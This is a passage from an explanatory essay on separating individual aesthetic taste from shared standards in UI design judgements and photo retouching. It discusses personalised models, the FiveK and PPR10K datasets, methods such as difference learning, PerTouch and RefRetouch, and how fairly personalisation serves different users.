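| Style and tone | Light, neutral colours that look trustworthy | Dark or rich colours that look expensive |
| Images | Photographs and illustrations that add warmth | Plain text and icons that keep attention on the task |
| Main action | One prominent button | More modes, filters and secondary actions |

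Designers often mentioned the same qualities, such as readability and a modern look, but weighed them differently or disagreed about which screens had them. Hume similarly observed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but when critics "come to particulars, this seeming unanimity vanishes".

The themes are plausible, but they don't prove that the designers have stable tastes. A person who must explain an earlier choice will usually find a reason, even if she nearly chose the other screen. GPT-5 also had instructions to describe the trade-off in each pair, so its output would have included one in any case. A designer with a stable taste for dark screens should choose them again in other pairs.

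### Personal and pooled models

Peng and colleagues tested this by training models to predict each designer's choices. They fine-tuned UIClip, the scoring model from Apple's experiment, on 360 of one designer's comparisons and tested it on 120 others that shared no screens with those 360. They also trained pooled versions on everyone's comparisons. In a second experiment, they put eight similar comparisons in GPT-5's prompt instead of training it, with either the designer's own answers or the group's average.

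| Model | Judgements supplied | Correct choice of screen | Correct choice and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip | None | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| UIClip | 360 from all designers | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| UIClip | 7,200 from all designers | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| UIClip | 360 from this designer | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | None | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 | 8 with the group's average answer | 57.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 8 with this designer's answer | 58.9% | 38.5% |

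The personal version of UIClip chose the right screen more often than a pooled version trained on 20 times as much data. This is evidence of stable individual taste, because a model can't learn to predict random errors. The pooled version was well ahead in the last column of their table, although Peng and colleagues write that personal models consistently did better. That column is a poor test because 39 per cent of all the labels were "the second screen is better", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten the personal version of UIClip.

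The advantage in choosing the right screen is also fragile. It amounts to about 65 of the 2,400 test judgements, which were all made on the same 120 pairs, and it depended on training UIClip on how strong each preference was. When the personal version was trained only on which screen had won, its accuracy was 57.2 per cent, no better than the large pooled version's, which was trained with the strengths. Edits don't come with a label for strength, though the amount of work an editor puts in is some indication of how much she cared.

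None of these models had learned the shared standard very well. Pairs of designers agreed 62.4 per cent of the time, so the answers of one randomly chosen colleague would predict a designer's choices better than any model in the table. A better pooled model might therefore outperform these personal ones, and a better personal model might improve even more. The experiment shows that the designers have some stable taste of their own, but it can't show how much.

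A second round of judgements could separate personal taste from error. Suppose the designers judged 100 of the pairs again and made the same choice 85 per cent of the time. Correcting for chance turns 85 per cent into 0.70, which covers shared and personal taste together. The shared part is 0.248, so the personal part would be about 0.45 and error would be the remaining 0.30. If they repeated only 65 per cent of their choices, shared and personal taste together would come to 0.30. The personal part would be about 0.05, and most of the disagreement would be error. Each designer judged each pair only once, so the published data fit either result. Peng and colleagues noticed designers changing their minds while deciding, so there is certainly some error.

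### From labels to edits

The designers in this study gave explicit labels and made no edits, so 0.248 doesn't estimate how much their edits would agree. Two designers may disagree about which of two flawed screens is better but make the same repairs to both, or agree about which is better but repair it in opposite directions. Nine seconds is also very little time to compare two screens. Designers in Apple's experiment spent over three minutes on each revision, which may have made their decisions more considered.

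Edits need to be repeated, as ratings do. If two retouchers edit a photograph differently, we can't say whether their tastes differ until we know how differently each would edit it on another day. Repeated edits are harder to compare than repeated ratings, however. An editor given the same crowded screen twice might delete a menu the first time and shrink the photographs the second. The two edits would have little in common, though she made both to create more space. It would be better to compare the direction of the changes, in this case toward more space, or to ask whether she would accept either version.

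We can also look for the four themes in edits, since a designer can make a screen denser or calmer, and darker or lighter. If a designer repeatedly changes drafts in one direction while colleagues with the same brief change similar drafts in the other, she is showing individual taste.

### The range of acceptable versions

People may also share a standard for which versions are acceptable but differ in which of those they prefer. *Predicting Range of Acceptable Photographic Tonal Adjustments* (Jaroensri, Paris and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to the brightness and contrast of photographs. Jaroensri and colleagues asked a crowd of people which versions of a photograph looked acceptable, and the answers gave a range of acceptable combinations of the two settings. The rejected versions had too much light, too little light or too little contrast. An algorithm trained on these answers then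 estimated the range for new photographs.

Within the boundary of acceptable edits, one retoucher may prefer airy pictures and another moody ones without either being wrong. Bennett and Finlayson cite evidence that people can differ in which brightness adjustment they like best. This also fits Kulka's view that we can state rules for faults more safely than rules for merits. It suggests that a model trained on edits should learn the boundary from many people and the preferred point within it from one person.

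The results on faces partly support this picture. Among middling faces, shared taste almost disappeared while private taste stayed just as strong, roughly as expected inside the boundary. But people also agreed about which faces were the most attractive, and Hume's readers thought Milton was excellent, not just acceptable. A shared standard can pick out excellent versions as well as rule out bad ones, so the model should still learn from the group which acceptable versions most people prefer.

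A deliberately underexposed photograph is a harder case. Suppose a photograph shows a singer on a dark stage, with light on one side of her face, and the retoucher darkens it until the microphone stand and most of her body disappear into black. A crowd that rejects pictures with too little light may well reject this one, even though the darkness is the effect the retoucher wanted.

One defence is that every photograph has its own boundary, and the boundary for this one may allow a very dark version. If so, an algorithm that has learned mostly from ordinary snapshots could easily put it in the wrong place. Another defence is that the crowd didn't know what the picture was for. Hume says we should judge a work by its purpose and from the point of view of its intended audience. People might accept the dark version as an album cover and reject it as a passport photograph. If the crowd knows it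 is an album cover and still rejects it, while other photographers admire it, the two groups have different boundaries.

The idea therefore holds only if we specify the photograph, the purpose and the group before anyone sees the edited version. Otherwise we could defend any picture by finding a purpose or group that suits it, so the boundary would exclude nothing.

The crowd's boundary is more useful for deciding which edits to check than for deciding which to discard. A system that discarded every edit outside it would lose the dark portrait, which may be the clearest evidence of this retoucher's taste, while a system that kept them all would also learn from her slips on the brightness control. If she darkens other stage portraits in the same way, or makes the same choice when she edits this one again, she meant the portrait to be dark.

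## Separating one editor's taste from the common standard

To decide whether a dark stage portrait shows a retoucher's taste, we need her edits of other photographs and other people's edits of the same one. In *Learning Photographic Global Tonal Adjustment*, Bychkovsky, Paris and colleagues (2011) describe MIT-Adobe FiveK, a collection that contains both. They hired five photography students from an art school, who each edited all 5,000 photographs in Adobe Lightroom. The students started from each picture as the camera recorded it and were told to make it pleasing, like a postcard.

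### Five retouchers, 5,000 photographs

The study measured differences on a scale where black and white are 100 apart and people can just notice a difference of 2.3. On average, the edited versions were 5.5 away from the drafts and 3.3 away from one another. Unrelated changes would have put the versions further from one another than from the drafts, so the students must have changed the photographs in broadly similar ways. But some versions of the same photograph were up to 23.5 apart. One student gave a scene the mood of a sunset, while another made the same scene look like daylight.

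Bychkovsky and colleagues then tried to predict the changes in brightness. Each change can be drawn as a curve that gives a new brightness for every old one. For example, a curve might lighten the shadows and leave the rest alone. A single number per photograph captured 90 per cent of the variation among the curves, so the models had to predict only that number. They used features such as the balance of light and dark tones, the brightness of the original scene and the position of any faces. The table shows the errors for one student, retoucher C.

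| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Leave the photograph as it is | 16.3 |
| Apply C's average curve to every photograph | 13.2 |
| Copy C's curve from the most similar of 25 examples | 11.5 |
| Linear regression | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process regression | 4.7 |

The best method works out the curve for a new photograph from C's edits of known ones, and gives similar photographs more weight. Its error is about twice the smallest difference people can notice. (These errors aren't comparable with the 5.5 and 3.3 above, because the researchers first stretched each photograph's brightness to the full range from black to white.)

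Few people will edit thousands of photographs to train a personal model, so the study used another retoucher's edits to learn which photographs need similar changes. It then picked a small set that would be most informative about the rest, and a new user has to edit only those. With 25 of C's edits, the error was 7.6, compared with about 10.6 for the other methods and 11.4 for Picasa, a photo program whose automatic setting was not trained on C's edits.

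Difference learning lets new users train the system on their own photographs. The system predicts what a known retoucher would do, then adds a prediction of how the new user will depart from that. Suppose the known retoucher is E, the new user is C, and the system predicts that E would brighten a photograph by 10. If C's edits of similar photographs were about 3 brighter than the predictions for E, the system predicts 13 for C.

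Retouchers E and C happened to edit very similarly. A model of E alone predicted C's edits better than the previous method did using only a small set of C's own edits. Difference learning did better still once it had three of C's edits, or two if the researchers chose the photographs. The researchers show this result only as a plot and warn that the number of edits needed may depend on which two retouchers are involved.

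Difference learning compares an editor with only one other person, so if C's pictures are 3 units brighter than E's, we can't tell whether C likes bright pictures or E likes dark ones. To estimate C's individual taste, as in the three-part split of the previous section, we have to compare C with a group.

### Taste or slip?

Suppose four retouchers brighten a photograph by 10, 12, 8 and 10, and a fifth brightens it by 22. The first four average 10, so the fifth is 12 above their average. Perhaps she likes bright pictures, or she dragged the slider too far. We can find out by comparing her with the same four people on other photographs. The table shows two possible results.

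| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Photo 6 | Average departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably taste | 12 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Probably a slip | 12 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, she brightens every photograph by about 12 more than the other editors do. In the second, she works much as they do except for one large departure, which accounts for the whole average.

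With only a few photographs, even a consistent average is partly luck. A cautious estimate therefore lies somewhere between her average departure and zero, which represents the group. If T is the variance of taste between retouchers and V is the variance of one retoucher's departures from photograph to photograph, then averages over n photographs vary between retouchers by T + V/n. Only T comes from taste, so its share is

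T / (T + V/n) = n / (n + V/T)

We multiply her average departure by this share. If V is three times T, the share is n/(n + 3), where n is the number of photographs. An average departure of 12 then gives an estimate of 3 from one photograph, 6 from three and 10.8 from 27.

This limits the effect of an ordinary retoucher's mistakes, because a single departure of 12 shifts the estimate by only 3. But the estimate also adapts slowly to retouchers with unusual taste, so someone who wants her pictures 12 brighter will still get them 6 too dark after three edits.

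An average can also completely hide an editor's taste. If she brightens portraits by 12 more than the other editors do and landscapes by 12 less, her average difference from them is zero, even though her preferences are strong. We could treat portraits and landscapes separately, but that leaves fewer examples of each. Difference learning avoids fixed categories by giving more weight to her edits of photographs similar to the new one.

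A consistent departure from the common standard may not reflect taste, either. If the fifth retoucher's screen is too dim, she will make every photograph brighter than she intends, and the results will look just like the first row of the table. The edits alone would not reveal the cause, so somebody would have to check the screen.

### What more edits can't reveal

The five FiveK retouchers were all photography students, and they had training in the same software and the same instruction to aim for a postcard. Suppose this background led them all to brighten pictures by 5 more than most people would like. We can write each edit as

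edit = s + b + t + e

where t and e are taste and error, as in the formula for ratings, s is the change that people in general would want and b is the bias the retouchers have in common. An s of 5 and a b of 5 produce exactly the same edits as an s of 10 and a b of 0. Another 5,000 photographs from the same students wouldn't help, and neither would a better model, because every edit contains the sum of s and b.

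*Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) connects this problem with a dispute in philosophy. Kant held that people who judge something beautiful expect everyone to agree, and that everyone would agree if they set aside their private interests. Researchers make a similar assumption when they average many people's scores to measure the quality of a photograph. Feminist critics such as Korsmeyer reply that supposedly universal standards tend to reflect the values of the people with the standing to set them. In the formula, averaging removes t and e but leaves b.

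Some collections build in a common standard on purpose. For *PPR10K* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), three professionals each retouched the same 11,161 portraits to the standards of portrait studios. A fourth expert checked the results, and the team made several rounds of corrections. This suits a studio that wants consistent work, but what the three versions have in common may partly reflect the fourth expert's taste.

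A different problem arises when people edit different drafts, as users of a photo app do. Suppose one user brightens her indoor photographs by 20 points and another brightens his beach photographs by 5. She may like brighter pictures than he does, or her drafts may have been darker. We could compare their edits of equally dark photographs, if both have some, but their drafts may also differ in ways nobody has measured.

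Personalisation makes such comparisons harder. Once a personal model has learned to brighten a user's drafts, she will stop brightening them herself. Anyone who looks only at her recent edits will think she no longer cares about brightness. To avoid this mistake, a company would have to record what the model did to each photograph before she saw it, or sometimes give her an unpersonalised draft.

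Both problems affect comparisons between collections. Liang and colleagues tested models trained on FiveK on portraits that their own retouchers had edited for PPR10K. They used the usual measure, PSNR, which is higher when two images match more closely. An increase of 6 roughly halves the typical error. On the first retoucher's edits, the best FiveK model scored 19.9, while the same type of model trained on PPR10K scored 25.6. The two groups of retouchers may have different standards, or the FiveK model may not have learned from enough portraits. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because the photographs, the retouchers and the instructions all differ between the collections.

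To address these problems, a study should give all the editors the same drafts, so that differences between drafts aren't mistaken for differences in taste. The editors should come from several groups, such as art students, wedding photographers and people with no training, so that one group's bias isn't taken for a universal standard. Each group needs several members, or we could mistake one person's taste for the group's. Everyone should also edit some drafts twice, to measure error. All the editors should use the same software and screens, and edit the pictures for the same purpose.

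If the art students brighten the drafts by 10 on average, the wedding photographers by 9 and the untrained people by 4, the preference for brighter pictures looks like a convention among trained photographers. If all three groups average about 10, that is evidence of a wider standard, though only for groups like these. The untrained people should also choose between finished versions, since they may know what they want without being able to produce it.

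FiveK meets the first requirement but lacks the different groups and the repeated edits. The same is true of the 50 paragraphs edited by three writers with similar training.

### One retoucher as the correct answer

Most research on automatic retouching doesn't use all five FiveK versions. Bychkovsky and colleagues concentrated on retoucher C because C ranked highly in their study of viewers' preferences, and others followed. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning of Parameterized Color Enhancement* (2020) describes training on C's versions as "common practice", and *Image Enhancement Based on Pigment Representation* (2025) still uses them as the correct answers.

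Retoucher C's versions are only slightly more popular than the others. In *DEAR*, Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues (2025) had 13,648 people compare the five retouchers' versions and an automatic one, with 25 votes on each pair.

| Retoucher | Chance of winning a comparison | Average number of settings changed |
|---|---|---|
| E | 57.9% | 11.5 |
| C | 57.2% | 10.6 |
| D | 52.1% | 7.8 |
| A | 50.1% | 10.6 |
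| B | 43.7% | 8.4 |

C came just behind E but still lost many comparisons. A test that treats C's version as correct therefore penalises many versions that viewers like better. Suppose C is the retoucher who brightened our example photograph by 12. A program that brightens it by 8, as another trained retoucher did, will score worse than one that brightens it by 13, even though nobody has asked viewers which they prefer. A method that sets a record on this test has come closer to C's style, but its edits aren't necessarily better.

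Hu, He and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure*, measured both similarity to C and viewers' ratings. Pix2pix, an earlier method, matched the overall spread of brightness in C's pictures by 92 per cent and the spread of colour saturation by 87 per cent, compared with 71 and 70 per cent for their own method. Yet viewers rated their method 3.43 out of 5 on average, Pix2pix 3.37 and C's own versions 3.66. Pix2pix was not rated higher despite matching C much more closely, though the difference in ratings is small and may not be due to colour and brightness, since Pix2pix also distorted edges.

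In *ATune*, Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami (2026) of Adobe trained a retouching model without expert edits. They made damaged copies of 10 million stock photographs (too dark, for example, or too hazy) and trained the model to work out how to restore the originals. People compared its edits of FiveK photographs with those of NeurOP, a model trained on FiveK's expert edits. They chose the Adobe model's edits 47 per cent of the time, with a margin of error from 41.5 to 53 per cent, so learning from an expert's edits gave NeurOP no clear advantage with viewers.

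Automatic quality scores can't simply replace C as the standard, however. Eight of the nine scoring programs that Goyal and colleagues used rated their model above NeurOP in this test, but the human raters did not prefer it. The best program matched the majority of raters on 64 per cent of pairs, while single raters matched the majority of the others only slightly more often, 67 per cent of the time.

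Training on one retoucher is a fair way to test whether a method can learn a given style, but mixing all five can lead a model to average their choices. Hu and colleagues imagine an artist who colours black-and-white apples red half the time and green the other half. A model that minimises average squared error will make them yellow, which the artist never chose. It would be better to keep the retouchers separate, report how close a method comes to each, and ask viewers about quality.

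### Current personalised methods

In *PerTouch*, Chang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on all five retouchers' versions. The generator takes a photograph and a map that sets each region's brightness, contrast, colourfulness and colour temperature on a scale from −1 to 1. A user can ask in words for, say, a brighter eagle, and a vision-language model changes the map, checks the result and tries again if necessary. The system also stores the user's final settings and the type of scene, so it can start from similar settings next time.

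For each of the five retouchers, PerTouch had a higher PSNR (25.1 to 27.5) than all four earlier methods. On a second measure of similarity, it was best only for retoucher A. For each test photograph, the researchers made the map from the retoucher's own edit, so the map already described how bright and colourful each part of that edit was. Producing a picture that fits such a map is useful but much easier than working out what the retoucher would want, so these results don't show that PerTouch can predict anyone's taste.

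The researchers also asked 50 people to choose the best of several methods' results for 30 photographs. Most of them picked PerTouch's nearly half the time. This is evidence of general appeal, but the comparison didn't use people's own edits. The researchers tested the memory with a single illustration, for which they had themselves added a liking for strong colours to the user's history. It is still unknown whether the memory can learn a person's taste from their real edits.

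*RefRetouch* (Weldengus, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that starts from a user's past edits. One part of the model compares a draft with its edited version and summarises the change as a list of 2,048 numbers. Another part uses those numbers to recolour a new photograph. The researchers trained the model on 95,000 images that they had altered with 800 Lightroom presets. For each new photograph, the model finds the three most similar drafts among the user's past edits and averages the summaries of those edits, giving the closest match the most weight. It needs no further training for a new user.

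The table compares its PSNR with that of two models which the researchers trained separately on the same user's edits.

| Collection | User's edits | RefRetouch | RSFNet (trained on the user) | AdaInt (trained on the user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveK | 20 | 22.95 | 22.52 | 20.12 |
| FiveK | 50 | 23.19 | 22.87 | 20.80 |
| FiveK | 100 | 23.34 | 22.66 | 22.49 |
| PPR10K | 20 | 21.75 | 22.01 | 21.28 |
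| PPR10K | 50 | 22.30 | 22.08 | 22.08 |
| PPR10K | 100 | 22.47 | 22.22 | 22.82 |

RefRetouch did best on FiveK throughout, but on PPR10K one of the two trained models beat it with 20 edits, and the other beat it with 100. A PSNR of 23 means a typical error of about 7 per cent of the full range from black to white, so RefRetouch's versions still differ recognisably from the retoucher's.

Choosing similar photographs matters a good deal. With 100 FiveK edits available, using the three from the most similar photographs gave a PSNR of 23.3, while averaging all 100 gave 21.9. We would expect this if retouchers edit different kinds of photograph differently, for example by brightening portraits and darkening landscapes.

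The results don't show how much of this success comes from individual taste. A retoucher's past edits also reflect the shared standard, and in the FiveK study a model of retoucher E predicted retoucher C's edits quite well. Weldengus and colleagues could test this by giving RefRetouch another retoucher's edits of the same photographs. If the results were nearly as good, the system would mostly have learned what the retouchers have in common. RefRetouch also doesn't use a known retoucher or group average as a fallback, so a mistake in one of the three chosen edits directly affects the result. Combining its search for similar photographs with an estimate adjusted towards the group average seems a natural next step.

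### Who benefits from personalisation

A good average result can hide large differences between users. Goree and colleagues asked 165 people to choose which of two photographs they enjoyed more, or to say that they liked both, liked neither or found the two too different. Each person judged 20 pairs that everyone saw and about 80 pairs of their own. The researchers then tested a personalised model from 2017, which adjusts a general prediction to the person's answers on the 20 common pairs.

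Personalisation barely changed the average accuracy, which was about 43 per cent without it. But the standard deviation between people rose from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points, so the model improved for some people and got worse for others. With 80 test pairs per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, even if the model suited everyone equally well. The original 6.5 points is therefore only weak evidence that the model suited some people better than others, but chance can't explain the rise to 12.9.

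The researchers also could not predict which people such a system would fail. They tried to use age, gender, race, education, first language and the content of the pictures to explain when a person would disagree with the photographs' existing average scores, but these factors together explained only 2.3 per cent of the disagreements. Most participants came through university mailing lists, so a broader sample might show clearer patterns.

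Viewers prefer some trained retouchers' edits to others. Four of the five methods in the PerTouch comparison matched retoucher B's edits most closely, though viewers liked B's versions least. PerTouch's typical error was about 30 per cent larger for retoucher A than for B. B changed fewer settings than most of the other retouchers, which may make B's edits easier to copy.

The best reply to Goree and colleagues is that their result counts against only one way of personalising, which is to learn from choices between photographs of different things. One participant wrote "I always pick the dogs", and twenty answers about dogs, landscapes and buildings may be little help in predicting the next 80. An edit leaves the subject unchanged, so it is better evidence of style. A system can also draw its estimates of one person's taste towards the group's, which limits the damage from a few misleading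 examples. The retoucher who wants her pictures 12 brighter than the group does would still get them 6 too dark after three edits, but a pooled model would leave them 12 too dark however many edits she made.

This reply seems right about the harm, but it doesn't remove the inequality. People whose tastes are close to the group's get good results at once, while people with unusual tastes have to edit many drafts first. A developer could hold back some of each user's choices and go back to the pooled model whenever it predicts those choices better than the personal one. With only 20 choices held back, though, an accuracy of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points, so the check would catch only serious failures. Developers should also report how well the system works for its worst-served users, since in this study average accuracy hardly changed while the differences between people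 doubled.
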